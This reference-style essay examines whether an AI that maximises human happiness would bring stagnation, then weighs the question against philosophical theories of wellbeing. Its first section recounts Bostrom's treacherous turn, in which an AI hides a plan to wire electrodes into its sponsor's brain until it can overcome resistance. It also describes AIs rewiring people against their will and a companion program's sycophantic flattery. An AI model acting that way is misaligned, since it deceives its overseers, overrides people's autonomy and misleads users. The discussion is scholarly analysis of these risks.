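# Happiness-maximising AI and the risk of stagnation

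## What a happiness-maximising AI would be, and why it might bring stagnation

A happiness-maximising AI is a hypothetical artificial intelligence whose only goal is to make people as happy or content as possible. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a version in 2001 as a way to keep very intelligent machines safe. Writers on AI safety have since used the idea mostly as a cautionary example, because a goal that sounds kind may have results nobody wanted. In the best-known stories, the machine kills people or replaces them with something easier to please. A less dramatic worry is that people would survive and feel fine, but would want so little that they no longer attempted much, and exploration, art and science would decline. According to the stagnation argument, such people would be worse off, whatever they said about their feelings.

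### What the machine would maximise

To maximise an objective is to take, out of all available actions, the one with the highest expected score. The scores come from a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every possible state of the world. For each action *a*, the system estimates how probable each outcome *w* is, multiplies that probability by the outcome's score, and adds up the products:

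expected score of *a* = Σ P(*w* | *a*) × U(*w*)

Suppose a fifty-year-old woman has begun to learn the cello, and an AI scores her happiness at 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. A good teacher has a 70% chance of raising her score to 8 and otherwise changes nothing, so the expected score is 7.1. A drug has a 95% chance of raising it to 9 and otherwise changes nothing, so the expected score is 8.8. These numbers are invented, but a happiness-maximising AI would compare options this way, and here it would choose the drug. Whether she ever plays the cello is not part of the calculation, because nobody included it in the AI's utility function.

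*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) uses the term "optimization power" for the ability to achieve goals of any kind in a wide variety of environments. A system with more optimization power compares more actions and finds stranger ones. Nothing about this ability would make the system decide that it had done enough. Capping the goal may not help either. In a 2014 essay for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, the philosopher John Danaher relates fellow philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that a careful reasoner never becomes wholly certain that it has reached its target, so it always has some reason to keep going.

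Designers would also have to express happiness in code. Bostrom (2014) points out in *Superintelligence* that programming languages have no built-in term for happiness, and that defining it in other human words only postpones the difficulty, because the definition must eventually be written in mathematical operators and memory addresses. Designers would therefore need a proxy objective, a measurable target that stands in for what they want, or a program that learns one from examples. Either way, they would run into Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once someone makes it the target.

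There are at least four things such a measure might be meant to capture, and the cellist can have any of them without the others. Pleasure is how good she feels from moment to moment, while playing or eating dinner. Contentment is being at ease with how things are and having few unmet wants; she can be content while playing badly if she does not mind. Life satisfaction is her own overall judgement of how her life is going, such as the 8 out of 10 she might give in a survey. Flourishing is wellbeing in a wider sense than feeling good, and it includes having learned to play and made friends in her quartet. In the month before a concert, she may be tired and restless but still satisfied with her life and flourishing.

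A powerful machine could raise a cello student's pleasure with a drug, her contentment by taking away her wish to play better, and her life satisfaction by lowering the standard against which she judges herself. Only flourishing would require her to learn the cello, and even then the machine would be maximising somebody's measure of flourishing, which might also leave things out. In *Happiness maximizer*, Yudkowsky describes how discussions of the proposal tend to move from maximising smiling faces to pleasure, then to happiness, then to "true happiness", and finally to an instruction to do what we mean. Each version is closer to what people care about but harder to write down.

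### From smiling faces to electrodes

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) wanted an alternative to Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the fictional rules that forbid robots to harm people. He thought any such rules would be ambiguous, and a very intelligent machine might search them for loopholes as a lawyer would. He preferred to give machines emotions. Engineers would first build fairly simple programs that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what these programs had learned into more intelligent machines as an innate value, so that human happiness reinforced whatever the machine had just done and unhappiness discouraged it. The machines would also learn to predict future happiness, along with measures such as health and wealth. Hibbard warned that a machine with the single aim of raising average happiness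 might learn to let unhappy people die, since their deaths would raise the average. He wanted machines to care for people as a mother cares for her children, valuing each one and putting her energy where a child needs it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI safety researcher, criticised the proposal in a book chapter circulated in 2006. He wrote that a network trained on pictures of smiling people might also accept a tiny drawing of a smiley face, and that a superintelligence built around that network might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called this contradictory because it assumes that a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy could not tell a smiley face from a human one. In the same exchange, he added that future recognisers would be more accurate than humans and that he had already moved beyond the 2001 design.

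Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories* (2008), answered that good results on familiar pictures do not guarantee good results on unfamiliar ones. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels. That allows 2^65,536 different images, and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them into "smile" and "not a smile". Any realistic set of labelled examples fits a vast number of these sortings, some of which count molecular smiley faces as smiles and some of which do not. If the examples include no such faces, how the machine classifies them depends on how it generalises.

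He then argued that Hibbard's plan would fail even with a perfect recogniser. While the machine is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing people, so the plan seems to work. Once the machine is strong enough, it can wire faces into a permanent smile.

Better image recognition may well solve the smiley-face problem, but it doesn't address this last point, and Hibbard (2012) conceded something close to it in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*. By 2008 he had replaced smiles with "long-term life satisfaction" as the thing to value. He wrote in the 2012 paper that his error was to overlook that the AI would modify humans to make them easier to satisfy, and he called the smiley-face dispute moot. His concession matters more to the question of stagnation than the dispute did, because the modified humans would still be alive and really would be satisfied.

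In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book, Bostrom imagines an AI whose final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it gives helpful answers, shows a delightful personality and earns money, and the sponsor grows more pleased as it improves. Then it becomes clever enough to see that it could achieve its goal more fully and reliably by putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. If it is not yet strong enough to overcome resistance, it may hide the plan until it is. Bostrom calls this change of behaviour the treacherous turn. Danaher, writing for IEET, retells other examples of Bostrom's, in which an AI with the goal of making people smile paralyses their facial muscles. If the programmers forbid it to touch the muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them.

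These thought experiments show that a goal, as worded, permits an outcome, but not how likely that outcome is. Danaher himself was unsure how much weight to give such far-fetched possibilities when discussing a machine far more capable than any that exists.

### The argument in five premises

The stagnation argument takes over the machine from these stories and adds claims about people.

1. An AI strongly optimises a measure of human contentment.
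2. The cheapest way to raise that measure is to remove wants or alter feelings, not to help people achieve things.
3. People without unmet wants stop striving and exploring.
4. Human striving is what drives progress.
5. People who lose striving and progress are worse off, even if they are content.

If all five hold, an AI that maximises contentment makes people worse off by succeeding at its task.

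Muehlhauser and Helm make the fullest case for premise 2. They compare two plans for an AI that maximises the satisfaction of human desires. It could build and maintain a utopia that caters to everyone's present preferences, or it could rewire people to be perfectly satisfied while lying quietly on the ground. They expect the rewiring to score higher, for two reasons besides the resources a utopia would require. First, a person's preferences are often incoherent, so no possible world satisfies them all. Second, different people's preferences conflict. If two cellists want the only vacant seat in an orchestra, the AI can't satisfy both by rearranging the world, but it can by removing one cellist's wish for the seat.

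The reasoning is sound for a machine that can alter people and has no rule against it. For a weaker machine, the easiest method may be honest help, as it was early on in Bostrom's sponsor example. So whether premise 2 is true depends on what the system can do and what its designers forbid, and it could be false of one generation of machines and true of the next.

Premise 3 is a claim about psychology, and speculation about it has drawn on addiction. In *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline*, Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) suggest that ever stronger ways of stimulating the brain's reward system could lead people to give up work, maintenance, reproduction and even care for their own health. They cite alcohol, opiates, gambling and computer games as precedents. They think reward stimulation alone is very unlikely to cause human extinction directly, and societies have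 so far coped with addictions that spread slowly or affected only a small part of the population. But addicts have a strong unmet want, while premise 3 concerns people who have none. Addiction is therefore evidence that pleasure can crowd out other pursuits, but it doesn't show what calm and satisfied people would do.

The last premise is about value. In *Losing the Future*, a supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares consider galaxies full of the smallest brains that can feel pleasure, each at its maximum forever. They say this would probably be a tragedy compared with the more complex and varied future it would displace, because happiness is only a fragment of what people care about. Hedonism, the view that only pleasure and the absence of pain make a life go well for the person living it, implies that these brains have excellent lives. A hedonist can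 accept the first four premises and reject the conclusion, or accept the conclusion for a different reason: idle people will eventually feel worse.

### Forced and gentle versions

In the forced version, the machine imposes contentment on people, usually by wireheading, which means producing pleasure by acting directly on the brain's reward system instead of through events in a person's life. (Some authors also use the word for an AI that seizes control of its own reward signal, which is a separate problem.) Some people might choose wireheading if a clinic offered it, but here they have no say, or the machine changes them so that they agree afterwards.

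In the gentle version, which needs no surgery, an AI system always soothes and pleases people, and they come back because they like it. The cellist comes home tired and, instead of practising, talks to a companion program that assures her she already plays beautifully. This is sycophancy, the tendency of an AI system to tell users what they like to hear. Endless entertainment tailored to her taste would have the same effect. Turchin and Denkenberger observe that a carefully designed reward can give intense pleasure without any physical intervention in the brain, and they cite games built around a numerical score as an example.

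Hibbard's original column hints at the gentle version. He reasoned that a machine that wanted to be with people might force itself on them, so designers should reward it when people want to be with the machine. It would then try to attract people without compelling them. Hibbard expected the relationship with the machine to become the most exciting thing in people's lives, and he thought this would be good.

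The two versions are weak at different premises. Forced contentment almost guarantees premise 3, since a machine that can rewrite wants can delete the wish to explore, but it requires powers over the brain that no system has. Gentle contentment requires only a pleasant program and a regular user, so researchers can study it now. But someone who is flattered by a program every evening still gets hungry, falls in love and envies the neighbours, so it is much less clear that they would stop striving.

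### What would stagnate

Stagnation is a lasting stop in development, and people who fear it may mean any of three things. The first is that an individual stops striving, like a cellist who stops improving. The second is that humanity as a whole stops achieving new things, so that no human writes new music or proves new theorems. The broadest is that civilisation, including its machines, stops producing new knowledge or technology.

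An AI could bring about the first two without the third. Hibbard predicted this outcome and was optimistic about it. He expected his machine to have "in every thought" the kind of insight that humanity owes to an occasional Euclid or Einstein, while people understood the machine about as well as pets understand their owners. *Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed* raises the opposite concern, arguing that a future without advanced AI would be one of permanent technological stagnation. Whether premise 4 holds therefore depends on which meaning is intended. Human striving drives human achievement more or less by definition, but whether it drives the progress of a civilisation that has capable machines is an open question. If it does not, the harm in premise 5 has to lie in what people lose by no longer taking part.

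### Would an intelligent machine make this mistake?

Richard Loosemore, a mathematical and physical scientist, thinks all scenarios of this kind are incoherent. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) starts with an AI that rewires people to be happiest while sitting quietly in jars. If a human being proposed this as the way to make everyone happy, he writes, most of us would question that person's sanity. Yet in the scenario, the machine is superintelligent and believes that benevolence may involve doing something to people violently against their will.

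Loosemore's more careful argument is that any intelligent system will know its reasoning can go wrong, because its concepts have blurred edges, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to cut its calculations short. When it announces the dopamine plan and its engineers protest, their protest is strong evidence of such an error. A machine that carried on regardless would know that its conclusions could be wrong, yet have to treat them as beyond doubt, which Loosemore calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He predicts that a machine with this contradiction would redesign itself to satisfy many weak constraints at once, much as he believes human minds do, so that no single statement of a goal could override everything else it knew.

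The standard reply is that an AI can understand a wish without being motivated by it. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. He applies it to this case in a passage of his 2014 book that IEET reproduces. The AI may understand that electrodes are not what the programmers meant, but its final goal is to make them happy, and it cares about what they meant only as a means to that end. The Future of Life Institute's *Friendly AI Aligning Goals* (2017) likewise lists making AI learn our goals and making AI adopt them as separate unsolved problems. In *Why are you imagining a smart AI doing such stupid, trivial things?*, Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point with a machine that has no false belief about happiness but steers towards making titanium cubes.

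This reply does answer the charge of contradiction. The engineers' protest shows that they dislike the plan, but it isn't evidence that electrodes fail to produce pleasure. If the machine's utility function scores only pleasure, the protest gives it no error to correct. If its goal were instead to do what the engineers meant, their protest would be evidence that the plan fails that goal. Yudkowsky replied that such a machine might rewire the engineers until they approved. Loosemore asked, reasonably, why a machine instructed to check first would rewire people before asking them.

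The reply does not address whether anyone will build a machine that maximises one fixed score. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that programmers cannot write down a complex final goal in advance, so a superintelligence would have to learn it. Learning a final goal means reasoning about how one's aims and beliefs fit together, and he thinks this reasoning can lead towards ethics, though he grants that a wish to maximise suffering might also be coherent. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* sets the more modest aim of building systems that follow instructions safely and reject options for rogue behaviour. Such systems could tolerate flaws in their values that would be disastrous in a maximiser. Success with either approach would weaken premise 1.

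Loosemore's objection applies much less to the gentle version. The contradiction he describes arises only when a machine overrides people who protest, and a user who enjoys the flattery does not protest. A companion program could accurately represent that the cellist would do better to practise and still praise her playing, if its training had rewarded praise.

Mathematical models of proxy objectives, controlled trials of AI systems and data from deployed systems bear on premises 1 and 2. Studies of animals and people bear on premise 3, and simulations of exploration on premises 3 and 4. Arguments about striving in a world of capable machines bear on premises 4 and 5. Philosophical theories of wellbeing and surveys of what people would choose bear on premise 5.

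## Philosophical theories of what makes a life go well

According to premise 5 of the stagnation argument, contented people who stop striving are worse off. Whether this is true depends on what wellbeing is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* defines it as what is ultimately good for a person. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) points out that this excludes wealth, which is valuable only as a means to something else. "Good for" is also narrower than "good". For example, the serenity of a Vermeer is good without being good for the painting. Similarly, a critic may find an idle life ugly or wasteful without having shown that it is bad for the person living it.

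Suppose an AI looks after a man called Martin all his life. He sits in his garden, eats well, chats with his neighbours and feels mildly, steadily pleased. He makes nothing, learns nothing and wants nothing he doesn't have. Without the AI, he would have become a boatbuilder and had a good deal of frustration and some great joys. Premise 5 is true of Martin if the boatbuilder's life would have been better for him. Showing that his life in the garden lacks something isn't enough to establish this, because the boatbuilder's life would lack things too, including peace of mind.

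Most philosophers follow Derek Parfit, who in 1984 sorted theories of wellbeing into three families. In hedonistic theories, the best life for someone is the happiest one; in desire-fulfilment theories, it is the one that best fulfils their desires; and in objective-list theories, certain things are good or bad for people whatever they want. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* quotes Parfit's definitions, then proposes a wider scheme.

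### Pleasure by quantity

Hedonists hold that pleasure and pain alone determine how well a life goes, and that they do so simply by being pleasant or painful. Someone who thought pleasure was the only good because it fulfils human nature would not be a hedonist in this full sense.

Jeremy Bentham, who gave the view its simplest modern form in 1789, measured a pleasure by its intensity and its duration. Buscicchi (2021), in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, describes the quantitative version as subtracting units of pain from units of pleasure:

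net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration of each pleasure) − Σ (intensity × duration of each pain)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Martin's garden gives him 4 units of pleasure a year for 80 years, for a total of 320. The boatbuilder gains 6 units in each of 50 good years and loses 1 in each of 30 bad ones, for a total of 270. Bentham would compare the two lives only by these totals, so he would conclude that the machine has benefited Martin. If the garden begins to bore Martin after 50 years and yields only 1 unit a year from then on, his total falls to 230, which is less than the boatbuilder's.

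A hedonist might hope that idleness always becomes unpleasant, because people get more pleasure from absorbing activities than from pursuing pleasure itself. Philosophers call this the paradox of hedonism. Buscicchi concludes that it is a contingent, practical problem that doesn't damage the theory. But because it is contingent, it can't protect Martin, since a machine that sets his feelings directly doesn't need absorbing activities to produce them.

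The best argument for hedonism is that things people don't enjoy seem to do them no good. In the workshop paper *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2003), the philosopher Roger Crisp imagines a woman who writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries and has all the virtues, but takes no pleasure in any of it. He doubts that such a life has any value for her. Many people will agree, but the case supports hedonism less than it seems to, because achievement could be worthless without pleasure and still add something to a life that has it. Crisp responds to a similar suggestion about appreciating art by asking why, if appreciation can add something alongside enjoyment, it can't do so on its own. But some things help only in combination with others. Baking powder, for example, improves a cake though it is no good on its own.

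Crisp also tries to explain why people rate achievement so highly. Hunter-gatherers who achieved more would have received more esteem and a larger share of the goods, and children form their values from the attitudes around them. The feeling that Martin has wasted his life may therefore be left over from a time when idlers were a burden. Crisp admits that pleasure has an evolutionary history too, but he trusts it more because all human beings have always sought it, while some cultures seem to have cared little for individual accomplishment. That is a reason to think pleasure is a good, but it hardly shows that nothing else is.

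### Swine and oysters

Thomas Carlyle called the hedonism of Bentham's followers a philosophy of swine because it values a pig's pleasures as highly as a poet's. For a modern version of the objection, Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, uses Fred Feldman's case of Porky, a man who spends many years in a pigsty enjoying sex with the pigs. Porky has no friends and no interesting knowledge, but also no injuries, loneliness or boredom. His life does not look like a good one, and making it longer doesn't seem to help. Martin's life is similar, though more respectable.

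The Cambridge philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart claimed that an oyster's life, if long enough, could be better than the best possible human life of finite length. This claim dominates the first chapter of Richard Kraut's book on wellbeing, according to *The Quality of Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. In Roger Crisp's version, a soul waiting in heaven must choose between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn and the life of an oyster. Haydn will be successful, cheerful and popular, and will die at seventy-seven. The oyster will experience only a mild pleasure, like that of floating very drunk in a warm bath. The angel in charge can't get rid of the oyster life, so he offers to make it as long as the soul likes. If Haydn enjoys 6 units of pleasure a year, his lifetime total is 462. An oyster that enjoys a hundredth of a unit a year will pass that total after 46,200 years.

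Some hedonists accept this result. Chris Heathwood, whom Bramble quotes, suggests that people recoil from Porky because his life lacks dignity, virtue or achievement, and that they mistake this for a lack of wellbeing. This answer is consistent, and anyone who gives it would also say that Martin's life goes well.

John Stuart Mill wanted to answer Carlyle without accepting so much. In *Utilitarianism* he added quality to intensity and duration as a measure of pleasure. He held that one pleasure is higher than another if all or almost all people who know both would refuse to give it up for any quantity of the other, even though it brings them more discontent. Mill also distinguished happiness from contentment. A creature with small capacities for enjoyment is the most likely to have them fully satisfied, but that does not make it happier. On this view, Martin is contented but not very happy.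 Mill would give little weight to Martin's own opinion, since Martin knows only the garden.

The standard objection to Mill is that higher pleasures are better either because they are more pleasant, which reduces quality to quantity, or because they are nobler, which makes nobility a good besides pleasure and means Mill is no longer a hedonist. Saunders, in *J. S. Mill's Conception of Utility*, defends him by treating quality and quantity as separate properties of a pleasure, which a person can trade against each other as a buyer does with wine. This keeps Mill a hedonist but makes his view less useful to critics of idleness, because a large enough quantity of the mild pleasures of a garden could, in principle, make up for their low quality.

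Crisp's own, bolder reply is that someone who has drunk a glass of cold lemonade and read *Pride and Prejudice* may judge that, however long the drink lasted, she would never enjoy it as much as she enjoyed the novel. If so, Haydn's life contains more enjoyment than the oyster's, however long the oyster lives. Crisp repeated the argument in a 2006 book, *Reasons and the Good*. Heathwood, reviewing the book, found it just about inconceivable that enjoyment, a psychological quantity, could behave this way. If it did, all the great meals, massages and heroin highs in history would contain less enjoyment than Heathwood will get the next time somebody quotes Mark Twain. The reader of Austen probably means that the novel mattered more to her, which is different from giving her more pleasure.

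Crisp's 2003 paper also considers a version of the case closer to a happiness-maximising AI. The angel offers to make the soul strongly want the oyster's experiences, even though it knows what Haydn's are like. Crisp then believed that to enjoy an experience is to want it for how it feels, so stronger wanting means more enjoyment. He concluded that the hedonist must "bite the bullet" and call the oyster life better for the altered soul. The published version, *Hedonism reconsidered* (Crisp, 2006), defends the older theory that enjoyment is a special tone of feeling. On that theory, changing what someone wants does not by itself change how much they enjoy an experience, so the AI would have to change their feelings too, which is no obstacle if it can do both.

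### Bramble's experience requirement

Ben Bramble thinks a hedonist can reject Porky's life outright. He starts from the experience requirement, the principle that something can benefit or harm a being only if it affects what her experiences are like. In support of it, he argues that fame and success can't benefit people without affecting their experiences, because if they could, they could also benefit people who had died, and nothing benefits the dead. Vincent van Gogh and Emily Dickinson, for example, had enormous success after their deaths, but their lives remain sad ones.

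Bramble grants that the argument is not decisive, since posthumous success might be good for van Gogh, but only slightly. A larger gap is his move from the claim that only experience matters to the claim that only pleasure and pain matter, which he openly takes for granted. Kraut (2024) agrees with hedonists that wellbeing is confined to what people can feel from the inside, but he rejects the idea that pleasure is the only good kind of experience. On his view, two equally pleasant lives can differ in wellbeing because one contains better experiences, and the boatbuilder's experiences may well be better.

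One of Bramble's two points against Porky is that bodily pleasures are not especially pleasurable, but are easy to notice because they have a place in the body and come on suddenly. The pleasures of love, learning and art build up slowly, spread through a person's whole experience and hold attention on something else, so people may have far more of them than they can detect by looking inward. This might be true, but there is no obvious way to check it.

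Bramble holds that a pleasure that brings nothing new in kind or degree adds nothing in itself to how well a life goes, though it may still be useful, as a morning coffee is useful for getting to work. On his view, one person is better off than another in some respect if and only if she has felt a kind of pleasure the other has not, or the same kind to a higher degree, or has escaped a kind or degree of pain that the other suffered. The best lives therefore have a great variety of very pleasurable experiences and little variety of severe pain.

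Bramble is a hedonist who would call Martin badly off. By the age of thirty, Martin has felt more or less everything his garden has to offer, and because Bramble doesn't count repeated pleasures, the next fifty years add almost nothing. Heathwood had complained that the oyster case mixes up low pleasures with monotony, since a person who enjoyed the same witty line of Austen for millennia would also have an unappealing life. Bramble's theory explains why that life is unappealing. But the theory treats pain the same way, so a thousand identical toothaches are in themselves no worse for a man than one, unless the later ones wear him down in some new way. That is hard to believe, and a hedonist who counts repeated pains will find it awkward not to count repeated pleasures.

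Even if the theory is right, the problem it identifies is the monotony of Martin's pleasures, not his idleness. Bramble thinks the pleasures of learning depend on what one has learned. If so, the machine would have to teach Martin something to give him those pleasures. If it could instead produce the same range of feelings by stimulating his brain, the objection would no longer apply.

### Getting what one wants

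According to desire theories, something is good for a person because she wants it. These theories appeal partly because they leave the choice of goods to her. Economists also found them convenient, since they could observe people's choices but not their pleasure. Desire theories also fit the fact that a person who wants to write a great novel wants the novel, not a convincing hallucination of having written it. For this reason, some philosophers move from hedonism to desire theory when they consider Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that simulates any life one likes.

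If a person's well-being depends on satisfying their desires, comparing two lives requires a rule for counting those desires. Suppose Martin has five desires, all satisfied, and a boatbuilder has a hundred, of which sixty are satisfied. The boatbuilder is better off if the rule is to add up satisfied desires, but Martin is better off if the rule is to count only frustrated ones, because he has none and the boatbuilder has forty.

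Parfit gave a counterexample to measuring wellbeing by adding up satisfied desires, which seems to be the way to defend striving. In his example, a drug gives no pleasure but causes a strong desire for more of it every morning, and the supply is free and never runs out. An addict satisfies an intense desire every day of his life, but nobody thinks this is a reason to start taking the drug. The addict acquires wants so that he can satisfy them, while Martin loses wants so that he has none unsatisfied, and in neither case does it seem right to judge the man's wellbeing by the total.

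Parfit's remedy was to give priority to global desires, which are about one's life as a whole. Most people would prefer not to be addicts, which explains why the drug is bad for them. This remedy doesn't help with Martin, because his only global desire is for things to go on as they are.

Another remedy is to count only what a person would want if he knew all the relevant facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an orphan who grows up in a monastery and chooses to remain a monk rather than become a cook or a gardener, because he has no idea what those lives are like. If Martin has simply never seen a boat, his life may be lacking according to this version of the theory. But the theory gives no reason to press a boat on him, because a desire theory counts only the satisfaction of desires a person actually has. He would first have to learn about boats and come to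 want one.

If the machine has worked thoroughly enough, Martin can visit a boatyard, understand everything about it and remain unmoved. He is then like John Rawls's grass-counter, a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that counting grass is the best life for her. Those who disagree usually suspect that desire theories get the relation between desire and goodness backwards. As Aristotle observed, people want things because they think them good, and wanting something doesn't make it good.

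### Satisfaction with one's life

L. W. Sumner, in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), identified wellbeing with satisfaction with one's life, provided that satisfaction is informed and autonomous. It is informed if the person would still be satisfied after learning the truth about their circumstances, and autonomous if the standards behind it are their own rather than the product of manipulation or an oppressive upbringing. The view is attractive because it gives weight to people's own judgments of their lives, but not to judgments that result from deception or brainwashing.

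How Martin came to be content therefore matters. If he was placid from birth, looked at other lives and liked his own, his contentment meets Sumner's conditions. If he wanted to build boats until the machine removed the wish, his satisfaction isn't autonomous and doesn't show that he is doing well. That doesn't mean he is doing badly, because Sumner's conditions only determine when to disregard Martin's opinion of his life and don't provide another way to judge it.

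It is also unclear why satisfaction should be good in itself. Crisp finds it hard to see how merely being satisfied could be a benefit unless satisfaction is a pleasant feeling, which hedonists already count. *Life satisfaction theories*, a working paper from the Happier Lives Institute, argues that these views can't be distinguished from the theory that fulfilling global desires is what matters. If so, life satisfaction theories have the same problem with Martin as that theory does.

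### Wants that shrink to fit

Sumner added his conditions partly because of adaptive preferences, wants that have shrunk to fit what a person can get. The economist Amartya Sen drew attention to them in the 1980s, when he argued against judging how well the poor are doing by how satisfied they feel. Landless labourers or downtrodden wives may learn to take pleasure in small comforts and stop wanting what they can't have. They may then report being content although they are still hungry, illiterate and overworked, and anyone who measured only their satisfaction would conclude that they need little help.

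Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) took its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster described this as a causal process that happens without a person's awareness, and he contrasted it with deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic or a Buddhist might. He asked why we should judge whether a social arrangement is just by how well it satisfies people's wants, when the arrangement may have shaped those wants.

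Satisfaction depends on the gap between what a person wants and what she has, so she can become more satisfied by getting more or by wanting less. A woman who wants ten things and has two is mostly dissatisfied. If she comes to want only those two, she is completely satisfied but has gained nothing. This is a central problem for desire and life-satisfaction theories, because lowering people's aspirations can raise their well-being as these theories measure it. Hedonism is less vulnerable, since hunger still hurts after a person stops hoping for a better meal, but where adaptation does remove the pain, a hedonist has to count that as a gain. Objective list theories avoid the problem entirely, because if being able to read is on the list, someone who can't read lacks that good whether or not she minds.

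Martin's case differs somewhat from hers. He has plenty to eat, and the machine could have given him a boatyard, so Sen's concern about injustice to the deprived doesn't directly apply to him. The weaker point, that his contentment is poor evidence of how his life is going, still applies. But scaling back one's desires isn't always suspect. A runner of fifty who no longer hopes to win races has adapted too, and most people would call that good sense. To condemn Martin's adaptation and approve of the runner's, a critic has to appeal either to how it came about, as Sumner does, or to what he lost by it. The second requires an account of what is worth having apart from anyone's satisfaction.

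### Lists of goods

An objective-list theory names several things that are good for people. The legal philosopher John Finnis listed life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness and religion. *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being* (Fletcher, 2013) proposes achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. Martin has happiness and pleasure, some friendship with the neighbours and perhaps self-respect, but no achievement and little occasion for virtue.

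The main argument for such theories is that they match people's judgements about particular cases. To test whether friendship belongs on the list, Fletcher imagines two people whose lives contain the same goods, then gives one of them an extra friendship. If her life now seems to be going better, friendship probably belongs on the list; otherwise, it probably doesn't. He treats the results as open to revision, since an apparent good may turn out to be a form of something already on the list. Knowledge, for example, might matter only as a kind of achievement.

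Critics find such lists arbitrary because nothing explains why these items are on them and others are not. Fletcher answers that every theory stops explaining somewhere. Hedonists have no informative reply when asked why pleasure is good for people, and their theory is in effect a list with one item. This seems right as far as it goes, but a longer list raises the problem of how much each item counts, which a one-item list avoids. Fletcher leaves that open. He allows that some amount of any one good might be enough for a good life, in which case Martin could be doing well on pleasure alone. He also allows that some goods might be indispensable, and then Martin might be doing badly however pleased he is. So a list can show that Martin's life lacks achievement without determining whether he is worse off overall than a frustrated boatbuilder.

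The more serious charge is alienation. Peter Railton wrote that it would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" if that good might fail to engage him at all. Fletcher replies that every item on his list involves liking or wanting. Friendship requires affection, and achieving something requires having aimed at it, so a person with these goods can't be wholly indifferent to them. This is a good answer for people who have the goods, but Martin doesn't have them and doesn't care. Telling him that achievement would be good for him means recommending something that doesn't engage him.

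Hedonists cannot press this objection, because their own theory faces it. Fletcher observes that if hedonism is true, pleasure is good even for an ascetic who dreads it. Bramble accepts this and rejects Railton's principle altogether. He imagines a retired colonel who despises tender feelings and, to his disgust, begins to love the daughter he had lost touch with. Those feelings might be the best thing that ever happened to him. If the colonel can be wrong about what is good for him, Martin could be too when it comes to boats.

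Hybrid theories hold that knowledge or achievement benefits people only when they enjoy or want it. These theories don't support forcing unwelcome goods on anyone, but they still give a reason to prefer the boatbuilder's life, since he would have enjoyed what he achieved. On such a theory, the machine harmed Martin by taking away the wish that would have let boatbuilding benefit him.

A theory of wellbeing has no direct moral implications, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Judging that Martin's life lacks something therefore does not justify forcing him out of the garden. Some people resist objective-list theories because they sound bossy, but one can hold a demanding view of the good life and still strictly oppose interfering in other people's lives.

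### Using human capacities

Perfectionism is an attempt to explain what the items on an objective list have in common. In the version that Thomas Hurka developed from Aristotle in 1993, things are good because they perfect human nature. Aristotle argued that the good of any kind of being lies in performing its function well, meaning the activity characteristic of that kind. He took reasoning to be characteristic of humans and concluded that the human good lies in reasoning well, which for him meant living in accordance with the virtues. If acquiring knowledge and carrying out difficult plans are part of human nature, then knowledge and achievement are good for humans, and the list need not rest on intuition alone.

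Martin's life rates lower under perfectionism than under any other theory. He has the capacities of a boatbuilder but leaves them unused, and on this view no amount of pleasure makes up for that. But Hurka's perfectionism doesn't require everyone to pursue the same kind of greatness. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the main theme of his later book *The Best Things in Life* is that there are many kinds of good and no one type of life is best for everyone.

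Aristotle's argument seems to confuse being a good human being with having a life that is good for oneself. Martin might agree that he is a poor specimen and ask why that should be bad for him. Hurka has since revived G. E. Moore's doubt that "good for" means anything beyond "good". A perfectionist who shares this doubt can call Martin's life poor without claiming that he is worse off, but Premise 5 is a claim about being worse off. Crisp also asks anyone who thinks the value of a life lies in fulfilling one's potential why Mozart seems to have achieved so much more than a mouse that excelled by the standards of mice.

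Perfectionists measure a life against human nature, which an AI with enough power over people might change. If future generations were born without the capacity to build boats, they would not be neglecting it by sitting in the garden. A perfectionist could still object to the change, but could hardly argue that those generations fell short of their own nature.

### Which theories condemn the idle life

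According to perfectionism, Martin's life is flawed in itself. It is also flawed according to any objective-list theory that includes achievement or knowledge, although such a theory can't establish that he is worse off on balance unless it weights the goods on its list. Kraut's view probably also implies that the life is flawed in itself, because it allows pleasant experiences to be poor ones. Mill and Bramble also find fault with the life, even if it never becomes unpleasant, but only because its pleasures are low or monotonous. Their objection would no longer apply if the machine could supply better pleasures.

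Bentham's hedonism gives grounds to condemn Martin's life only if it makes him less happy in the long run, either because he grows bored or because he would have enjoyed himself more as a boatbuilder. Any hedonist who accepts the oyster's life must agree.

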